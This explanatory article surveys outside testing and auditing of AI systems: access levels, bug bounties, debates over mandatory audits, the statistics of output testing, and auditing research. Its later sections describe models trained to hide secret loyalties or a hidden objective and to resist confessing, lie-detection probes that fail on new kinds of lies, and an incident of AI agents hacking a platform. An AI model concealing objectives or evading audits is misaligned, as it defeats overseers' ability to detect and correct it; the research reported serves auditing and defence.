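# Third-party auditing and public access to AI systems: bug bounties, civil-society testing and their limits

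## What outside testing of AI systems is and who does it

In outside testing of AI systems, people who did not build a system and do not sell or deploy it examine the model, a product built on it or the company behind it. Developers also run tests before and after release, but they have a commercial interest in the results and decide how much to publish. This is the main reason customers, regulators and insurers want outside testing. Outside testers include specialist non-profits, government institutes, security researchers working for rewards, academics, journalists and charities. How much they can find out depends a good deal on how much access they have.

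In 2026, METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, placed a researcher inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for several weeks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher had access to internal systems and tested the software Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for severe misbehaviour. METR included the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models under agreements with it. They also shared the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

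In June 2026, analysts at the US arm of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a charity, opened new accounts with Meta's public chatbot and typed in 400 questions about voting and elections, resetting the chatbot's memory after each one. They put the same questions to five other companies' models automatically. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 29 percent of the answers to ordinary voter questions in English were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Meta's chatbot twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

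METR and ISD are both third parties, but METR had more access. METR's staff could have typed in ISD's questions, while ISD's analysts had no way to study Anthropic's monitoring software or even to establish whether Meta's reset command fully cleared the earlier conversation.

### The basic terms

An *evaluation* is a test that measures what a system does or can do. For example, MirrorCode, a set of tasks from METR and the research group Epoch AI, tests whether AI agents can rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code.

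An *audit* checks a system or a company against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. ISD could measure the share of accurate answers without deciding what share would be acceptable, but an auditor needs such a standard to reach a verdict. An early example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and places this review among the first audits to reach the lowest. The paper argues for more auditing of this kind, and three of its many authors work at METR.

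Writers in the field do not strictly separate "audit" from "evaluation." *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines AI audits as structured evaluations. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" to cover both evaluation and *verification*, which means confirming that a specific claim is true.

*Red teaming* is an attempt to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. ISD's analysts did a mild form of it by asking leading questions that contained false claims about elections, to see whether the models would accept them. In English, no model accepted a false claim more than 4 percent of the time.

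A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws that fall within published rules. A developer might offer a fixed sum for any jailbreak, an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should block. *Coordinated disclosure* means telling the developer about a flaw first and publishing after an agreed period for fixing it. A researcher who finds that a chatbot leaks other people's conversations might write to the company, wait ninety days, and then post the details.

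The terms first-, second- and third-party testing come from quality control. In first-party testing, a firm checks its own work, as Anthropic does when it tests a Claude model before release. In second-party testing, a customer checks a supplier's work, as when a bank tries out a model before building it into its app. In third-party testing, someone who is neither the supplier nor the customer does the checking.

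Auditors hired by the developer are hard to classify under this scheme. Some writers on algorithmic audits call them second parties because they work for the company they examine. Brundage and colleagues count them as third parties, but want them to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. Rival developers are also hard to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems, and each meets the definition of a third party to the other's models, but as a competitor it has a stake in the results.

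A third-party tester is not necessarily independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which independent evaluators use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and continue testing over time. METR, for example, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and discloses that these companies have given it model access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model). A tester in that position can still publish critical findings, but it depends on the companies it assesses for some of its resources.

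### Two ancestries

Red teaming and bug bounties come from security research. In a penetration test, a company hires experts to attack its own network under agreed rules. They look for weaknesses that nobody had listed, combine small ones and report the steps they took. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the network is secure, since, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a real attacker with a state's resources might still get through.

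The other precursor is the audit study from social science. Researchers send a landlord or an employer two applicants who match on everything that should matter, such as income or experience, but differ in one trait, such as race. A single refusal means little, but if one group of applicants does worse over many trials, the gap is evidence of discrimination. Researchers don't need to know how the landlords or employers made their decisions.

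This logic also works well for software, which a tester can question thousands of times. ISD compared languages in much the same way, putting the same 150 voter questions to each of six models in English and again in Spanish. Across all the models, 71 percent of the English answers were accurate and complete, against 55 percent of the Spanish ones. ISD asked each question only once, and a model can answer the same question differently on another day, so a difference on any single question means little. The overall gap is more reliable because it rests on 900 answers in each language, and all six models did worse in Spanish.

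### Four levels of access

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. For each input, the model computes intermediate values, called activations, and uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text. Ordinary users see only the output text. Casper and colleagues took the terms black-, grey- and white-box access from security and software testing, and added outside-the-box access to cover related material other than the model itself.

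| Level | What the tester sees | Who usually gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The output for any input the tester chooses | Anyone with an account, including academics, journalists and charities; most specialist evaluators |
| Grey-box | Some internal information too, such as output probabilities or chains of thought | A few specialist evaluators and government institutes, by agreement |
| White-box | The whole model, including weights and activations | The developer's own staff; anyone, if the developer has published the weights |
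| Outside-the-box | Training records and data, source code, internal test results, logs, staff | The developer's own staff; a few outside assessors, for selected items |

Accounts differ somewhat on who gets what level of access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access as typical for trusted third-party auditors, and grey- or white-box access as typical for regulators. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most evaluators of the leading models had black-box access through an API (a channel through which software sends queries to a model), and that deeper access was rare and at the developer's discretion. Their account is probably the better guide to actual practice, since Vadlamani and colleagues outline a range of possible arrangements for AI systems in general. Access has expanded a little since then.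 METR's 2026 risk report drew on raw chains of thought from four companies, which Brundage and colleagues had said evaluators rarely, if ever, received.

The boundaries between types of access are not firm. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, as a form of white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues classify custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. Casper and colleagues also describe an in-between arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any computation on the model remotely but cannot copy its weights. Readers of an audit therefore learn rather little from the label alone, and Casper and colleagues want auditors to state exactly what access they had and which methods they used.

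A tester with black-box access may query a company's consumer app or reach its model through an API. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form of access to a trained model and the minimum that an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. The paper also says that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the tester queries the same system that the public uses. ISD reached five of the six models it tested through developers' APIs, which do not necessarily include the instructions, filters and election safeguards that a company adds to its consumer app. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that a voter using the app might have seen different answers.

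### By agreement, by open invitation, or uninvited

Testers who work by agreement negotiate their access with the developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist non-profits and government-backed institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on the safety of the most advanced models. Many have a speciality, such as deception by AI systems at Apollo Research and biological risks at SecureBio. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

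Outside testers can get a short period of early access, review the developer's own risk report, or work on the developer's premises. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. They took no payment from the company, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their report. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs.

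The public rarely gets to read the terms of agreements that give outside testers access to AI systems. METR has been more open than most about its terms. In the pilot for its risk report, any company could drop out silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledges that it allowed this partly because it needed good working relationships with the companies.

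In an open invitation, the developer publishes rules and anyone who accepts them may take part without individual negotiation. Bug bounties are the main form, but Casper and colleagues also mention OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge, one of several programmes through which developers have brought outside researchers into their own testing. A bounty can attract far more people than any contract could, and it can run all year. But the developer still decides which systems are open to attack and which flaws earn money.

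Uninvited testers do not seek the developer's permission. They use the product as a customer would, or work from records they can obtain without the developer's help, and they choose their own questions. ISD works this way, as do many academics and journalists. In 2024 the news outlet Proof News brought local election officials and others to Columbia University to test several AI models. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that Meta's Llama 2 had told testers that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows.

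Outside testers who choose their own questions also choose their own criteria, which the developer can reject. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it and argued that it was biased because it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by a different measure, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same rate of reoffending for defendants of every race. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that two analyses of the same data can conflict when nobody has fixed the standard of fairness beforehand.

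The three routes overlap in practice. METR's risk report, for example, combined what the four companies had shared with tests of models anyone could use. The uninvited route is also not equally open to everyone. Adan and colleagues stress that the computing power and other resources for serious testing are concentrated in a few rich countries.

Uninvited testing is better than contracted testing for some purposes, though. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a company notices customers who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would undermine such a test. The tester has to look like any other customer, and needs the developer to promise not to punish them for breaking its terms of use.

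## The arguments for and against requiring outside testing

A legislature could turn that promise into a legal duty, one of several that people have in mind when they call for compulsory outside testing. A law could make developers hire an auditor every year, give researchers access to their systems or data, run a channel for flaw reports, or refrain from punishing good-faith testers. According to Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, Illinois is the first US state to require a yearly audit from developers of the most advanced models, starting in 2028. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms and search engines give researchers access to data, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes in its discussion of access to AI systems. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* finds that general-purpose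 AI does not yet have the same reporting channels, legal protections and bounties for outside testers as software security.

An argument for one of these duties may not support another. An auditor who can read internal records can help show whether a developer exaggerates its safety measures, but a reporting channel would hardly help with that. A thousand protected volunteers will probably discover that a chatbot gives bad advice in Tagalog sooner than one audit team would. The objections also apply to some duties and not others. A shortage of qualified auditors is a reason to delay an audit requirement, but it is irrelevant to a rule against suing researchers.

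### The case for a requirement

Most arguments for compulsion fit the following outline:

1. Developers gain from favourable results, so their own tests deserve less trust.
2. A developer's staff cannot foresee everything that a very large public will do with a model.
3. Outsiders cannot check published safety claims without non-public information.
4. The people a system affects should have a say in what counts as harm.
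5. Developers will not accept adequate outside testing unless the law makes them.

Therefore, the law should require outside testing. Without the last premise, the argument shows only that outside testing is useful.

Few people dispute that developers benefit from good test results. Brundage and colleagues compare in-house testing to companies "grading their own homework", an approach with a mixed record in other industries. OpenAI makes a milder case for outside assessors, saying they protect "against self-confirmation". Even an honest team can look for the failures it expects and miss others. But hiring an outsider does not by itself remove the conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to safety claims based on tests by either the company or vendors it has picked, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit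 and fund evaluators.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, points out in its overview *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. This argument for outside testing rests more on the need for varied testers than on doubts about developers' honesty. A single audit firm with a fixed plan has much the same difficulty as the developer, so the argument supports researcher access and reporting channels more than a yearly audit.

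Checking a company's published safety claims requires seeing its records. A company may report that a model passed a test for dangerous abilities, but Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of the test, whether the result generalises, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. Having more people type questions into the public product would not settle this.

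Deciding what counts as harm is partly a question of values, as it was in the dispute over COMPAS. When a hired auditor applies the developer's criteria, the developer alone makes that decision. The voluntary accord that President Trump and technology executives signed in September 2026 has this weakness. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" on whether AI systems work as their designers intended, although a system that does so can still harm people.

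The argument for requiring outside testing also assumes that companies must be compelled. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, told NTIA that voluntary measures are "insufficient" because private companies respond to whatever affects their profits. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, as saying that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate".

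The events of autumn 2026 support this premise only in part. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but adds that the partners are credible and that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. So developers do accept some outside testing without a law. A law could still change who sets the terms. Brundage and colleagues find that developers now have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

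### Objections and replies

A favourable audit may lead people to trust a system more than the evidence warrants. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how an evaluator could agree to a narrow scope and issue a good report, which customers then take for an endorsement of the whole system. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

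The usual reply is that auditors should state what they examined and how sure they are. Brundage and colleagues designed their four assurance levels for this purpose. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An honest auditor today would therefore have to report that the company might have misled them. Regulators and insurers can use such a report, but ordinary customers may notice only the word "passed".

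One argument against requiring outside testing is that AI auditing has no agreed standards and is not yet an established profession. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of this kind. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) complains that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". In Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, Miles Brundage says that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises US financial auditors, has about 800 staff, probably more than the whole field of AI assurance. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.

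*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post about New York's AI safety law, argues that the legal duty has to come first and that regulators can then set minimum criteria, because nobody has a strong reason to write standards until someone must meet them. The think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to build up the supply of assessors with grants, competitions and funding. Both proposals seem sensible, but neither produces experienced auditors quickly. If the duty takes effect before there are enough of them, developers will hire whoever is available. Illinois has left some time for preparation by putting off its first audits until 2028.

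Part of the problem is scientific, and more staff would not solve it. The Center for Democracy and Technology says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A regulator can therefore specify a test without knowing whether a good score predicts safe behaviour.

Audits have fixed costs, which burden small companies more than large ones. Desai warns that if assessment is too expensive for smaller firms, it will leave gaps across the market. Lawmakers can exempt smaller firms, as Illinois does by requiring audits only of frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A revenue threshold works for the most advanced models, which few small firms can afford to train, but less well for products such as hiring software, because a small vendor's tool can still reject thousands of applicants. Speakers at Fathom's briefing, including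 staff of organisations that carry out or promote independent evaluation, argued that such evaluation makes systems more reliable and so speeds up their adoption.

One objection to requiring outside audits is that their findings can soon go out of date, since a developer may change a model, its instructions or the surrounding software several times between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues accept that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks", so they want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them fails. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance in depth, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and leave fast-changing behaviour to automated monitoring. Desai describes a similar service already on sale for AI agents, offered jointly by the accountants' body AICPA and the company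 AIUC, which includes retesting every quarter. The objection is therefore much stronger against a yearly verdict on a model than against a yearly check on how a company decides what to release.

The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in investigations and litigation. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. A company that expects its audit report to be used in court has a reason to write less down and tell the auditor less. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this risk by publishing only summaries or redacted versions and giving the full report to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, though a court might still order a company to hand over the full report.

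The better reply is that the same evidence is useful to people whom a system has injured, and that a developer can reduce the danger by fixing the problems an auditor finds. Cooley itself says one benefit of audits is that they can reveal weaknesses before these lead to enforcement or litigation. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* opposes any confidentiality agreement that would keep findings from regulators. A legislature could combine the two positions by guaranteeing regulators the full report while restricting its use in private lawsuits, though this would disadvantage injured people.

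Outside access also puts trade secrets and security at risk, though companies already share sensitive material with financial auditors and penetration testers under contract.

### Who takes which side

Few people or organisations in this debate reject outside testing. The disagreement is over whether to make it compulsory and who should control it. Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

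Brundage and colleagues want all frontier developers to undergo audits. To speed adoption, they list clearer insurance coverage and audit requirements in government purchasing, which would both put pressure on developers without creating a general legal duty to undergo an audit. Several co-authors work for organisations that could gain from demand for audits, including the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company.

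The Center for Democracy and Technology, which has no such business to gain, is more cautious. It says outside assessment must meet eight conditions to be effective. It fears that a poor scheme could protect companies more than people, overlook the most important causes of risk, and neglect the harms that affect people most.

Developers praise outside assessment, but usually in terms that leave it optional. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that it may help to confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives independent evaluations "a critical role" in safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September 2026, proposing to place evaluators inside frontier companies with a right to publish, subject to some redactions. None of these statements endorses an audit law.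 A company can value outside testing and still prefer to choose the tester, and in September OpenAI published its own principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles include time to fix findings before publication.

The White House has favoured voluntary commitments. Trump called the September accord "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "police yourselves". In August, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had criticised "secret, voluntary rules" after the administration declined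 to publish a framework for evaluating AI models. But the administration has also used compulsion. According to Fortune (2026), in June it used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market until the company strengthened their security.

Firms that sell assessments stand to gain from a testing requirement and from rules about who may do the work. Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality checks. These demands are reasonable, but they would also favour established, accredited firms like Schellman. The accounting firm EY stresses the value of voluntary assessments and of recognised criteria for them.

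Non-profit evaluators have interests too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on every frontier company to embed evaluators who have no other significant business with it and who keep full editorial control. Bak-Coleman replies in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of the forum's twelve member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement. These ties are a reason to have someone other than the evaluators judge who counts as independent, though they do not make the letter's conditions wrong.

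### Does the comparison with financial auditing hold?

Supporters of audit laws often compare AI audits to financial audits. Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders check financial statements more rigorously than AI, and propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. But financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, which don't exist for model safety.

A company prepares its accounts under detailed accounting standards. A financial auditor then compares a sample of entries with invoices, bank records and stock counts, examines the company's controls, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present its finances fairly. The opinion does not cover whether the company is a good investment.

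Some AI auditing works in much the same way. Suppose a developer says that it tests every model for help with biological weapons and holds back any model that scores above a set threshold. An auditor can compare this claim with test logs, release dates and the names of those who approved each release, but has no rulebook for judging whether the threshold is low enough. The Illinois law focuses more on checking facts than on making such judgements, since it has auditors examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how its internal controls work. Cooley still expects AI audits to involve judgements about catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of safeguards, and sees this as a major difference from the audits that companies already know.

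AI audits also differ from financial audits because a model's answers can change depending on who is using it, while a company's accounts for a past period stay the same whoever reads them. Krywko describes an experiment in which researchers at the non-profit Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied what they told the model about the user's identity. Models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when told that the user worked for an AI company, though the effects were small on average.

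Compulsory financial audits came before many of the rules for conducting them, which weakens the objection that AI auditing lacks settled rules. In 1933, US law began requiring independently audited accounts from companies offering shares to the public, but the accounting profession's main rule-making committee did not issue its first bulletin until 1939. However, New York had licensed public accountants since 1896 and their bookkeeping methods were centuries old, whereas AI auditors have neither an established profession nor old methods to draw on. This history supports requiring developers to let outsiders check whether they did what they said they did, but gives much less support to requiring certification that a model is safe.

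*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers assessors a rubric that separately rates the process by which a team designed, built and deployed a system and the quality of the result. A developer could then receive a good rating for following its procedures and a poor one for the resulting system.

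## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

The least demanding way for an assessor to measure a system's results is to send inputs and count how often a problem appears in the outputs. This requires only black-box access. How much the count can establish depends on how many queries the assessor can send and how rare the problem is.

### What counting outputs can establish

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and an auditor sends it 100 applications from each of two groups. The model approves 50 in the first group and 45 in the second. The gap is 5 percentage points, but another 200 applications would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from one such sample to the next:

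SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and n is the number of queries per group. With rates of 0.50 and 0.45 and n = 100, the standard error is about 7.1 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated 5-point gap, so it runs from about −9 to +19 points. The auditor can't tell which group the model favours, or whether it favours either.

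With 1,600 applications per group and the same approval rates, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points, which excludes zero. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so sixteen times as many queries cut it to a quarter. If the true rates are 50 and 45 percent, an auditor who sends 1,600 applications per group will detect the gap about four times in five, while one who sends 100 will detect it about one time in nine. A report of "no significant gap" after 100 queries per group is therefore weak evidence that no gap exists.

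Rare failures take far more tests to rule out. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when n times p is about 3. By this "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 clean tests put the rate below 1 percent, while ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests. At that rate, a chatbot that held ten million conversations a day would still fail a hundred times daily.

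Few outside testers could run that many tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that limits on how fast customers may query a released model can prevent statistically significant results. Time is often short as well. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester running 300,000 tests in five days would have to run about 42 a minute, day and night, and a person or program would have to judge every answer.

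Both calculations assume that the test prompts are a random sample of what the model will meet in use, so they don't cover failures that need a trigger the tester never sends. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with up to 32 billion parameters that were trained to secretly favour one party. Black-box techniques, including an automated auditor, missed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured. Even that knowledge did not make the results conclusive, because when the auditor knew both the favoured party and the trigger, the original version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70 percent of the time without any loyalty training.

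### Trading one resource for another

Developers resist giving deeper access, partly to protect trade secrets and private data, so it would be useful to know whether an auditor could make do with more queries or more computing power instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by simulating auditors with different resources. Their procedure has seven steps:

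1. Choose what the auditor wants to find out, such as the size of a fairness gap.
2. Choose a score for the auditor's performance, such as the average error of its estimates.
3. Build a *probe*, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. It turns the information available from the model into an answer, and the researchers train it on examples for which they know the truth.
4. List the resources and the amounts of each to try.
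5. Train and score a probe for every combination of amounts.
6. Repeat this with several probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a bad design doesn't make a resource look useless.
7. Draw curves through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map.

The curves show which trade-offs an auditor can make. If the same curve passes through "deep access, few queries" and "shallow access, many queries", either combination can replace the other. Extra queries cannot make up for a lack of anything else if they never lead to a better curve.

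Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power. The lowest level of access gave only the model's final answer. The next level added the numerical scores behind that answer, and further levels added the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or example replies, and computing power by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

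| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting swapped answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 question-and-reply pairs per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
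| Score | Average error of the estimate | How well the probe separates swapped from honest answers | How well the probe separates lies from honest replies |

In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Larger probes reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because the difference can be calculated from the model's outputs alone. The benefit from computing power comes partly from the experiment's design, because the probe had to learn from examples how to compare two groups. A human auditor would subtract one average from the other, as in the loan example.

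The second task simulated a developer who cheats. The auditor asks for the model's answer to one input, and the developer returns the model's answer to another. The researchers chose substitute inputs that resembled the original and had about the same confidence score, but received the opposite decision. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

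When the probe received only the yes-or-no decision, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the confidence score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to only about 0.7, partly because it includes probes trained on a single query per model. Extra queries helped little beyond about 100 per model.

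Cheating was much easier to detect when the researchers stopped matching the confidence scores. Most of the substitutes were then borderline cases, and the score alone was enough to identify them almost every time.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with published weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A separate instruction, which the probe did not receive, told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to hidden layers and about 0.06 when it had access to some. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

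Here an auditor can make up for some missing access with more data, but how well this works depends on the model. On average, 3,000 examples without access to hidden layers gave an AUROC of 0.90, close to the 0.92 from 100 examples with access to one hidden layer. For Mistral, the 3,000 examples did better (0.88 against 0.85, with the largest probe), but for Qwen they did far worse (0.88 against 0.98). A regulator who used the Mistral results to decide how much data could replace access to Qwen's hidden layers would leave auditors with much weaker evidence than expected.

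More data can replace access only if the outputs contain some trace of what the auditor is looking for. Repeated queries make a faint trace easier to detect, which is why they helped with fairness gaps and, to a degree, with lies. A bare yes or no contains no trace of a well-chosen swap, so repeating the question doesn't help. Goyal and colleagues therefore want auditing rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit.

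The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. In one of the new settings, a user announced a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question, and the model lied by choosing an answer other than its usual one. In this setting, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and access to hidden layers made the results somewhat worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which was absent here. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

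The study has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five numbers as input and are much simpler than a modern chatbot. In the fairness task, the simulated auditors also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers trained them on 1,155 models whose true gaps were known. But a human auditor can choose each question based on the last answer, read internal documents and interview staff, and the simulated auditors could do none of these. Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources. They did not test access to training data or permission to train the model, both of which have mattered a good deal in other experiments.

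### Finding a hidden objective

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and a black-box tester cannot examine the model separately from the filters around it. A tester with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, or train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as input-output auditing.

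In 2025, researchers at Anthropic made a direct comparison by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to investigate it. The objective concerned *reward models*, which developers use in training to score a model's answers in place of human raters. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about reward models' odd preferences, then trained it to satisfy those preferences and conceal that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the same documents. Their version recommended films for no good reason, wrote numbers with needless decimal places and put population figures in brackets after country names.

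*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the game found the hidden objective. The successful teams had the model's weights and its training data. The team that failed could only query the model through an API, and Goyal and colleagues cite this difference as evidence for the value of access. The evidence is fairly weak, since only one team had such limited access and teams differ in skill. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the game also can't show which of the two made the difference.

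Later work suggests that both helped. In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that played the same game many times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. A single agent solved the game in 13 percent of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it in 42 percent. The key tools were a search through the training data and interpretability tools, which are used to infer what a model's activations represent. The percentages may somewhat overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop it.

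Black-box methods revealed some information about the reward models' preferences from the original model. They did so in 1.2 percent of results when testers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4 percent when they had it continue a third-person description of "the assistant". But in the replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, both methods failed almost completely once the model had been trained not to confess. An automated interrogator also got almost no confessions, even when it had been given the secret. An auditor's results with only black-box access therefore depend on how thoroughly the model has been trained not to confess.

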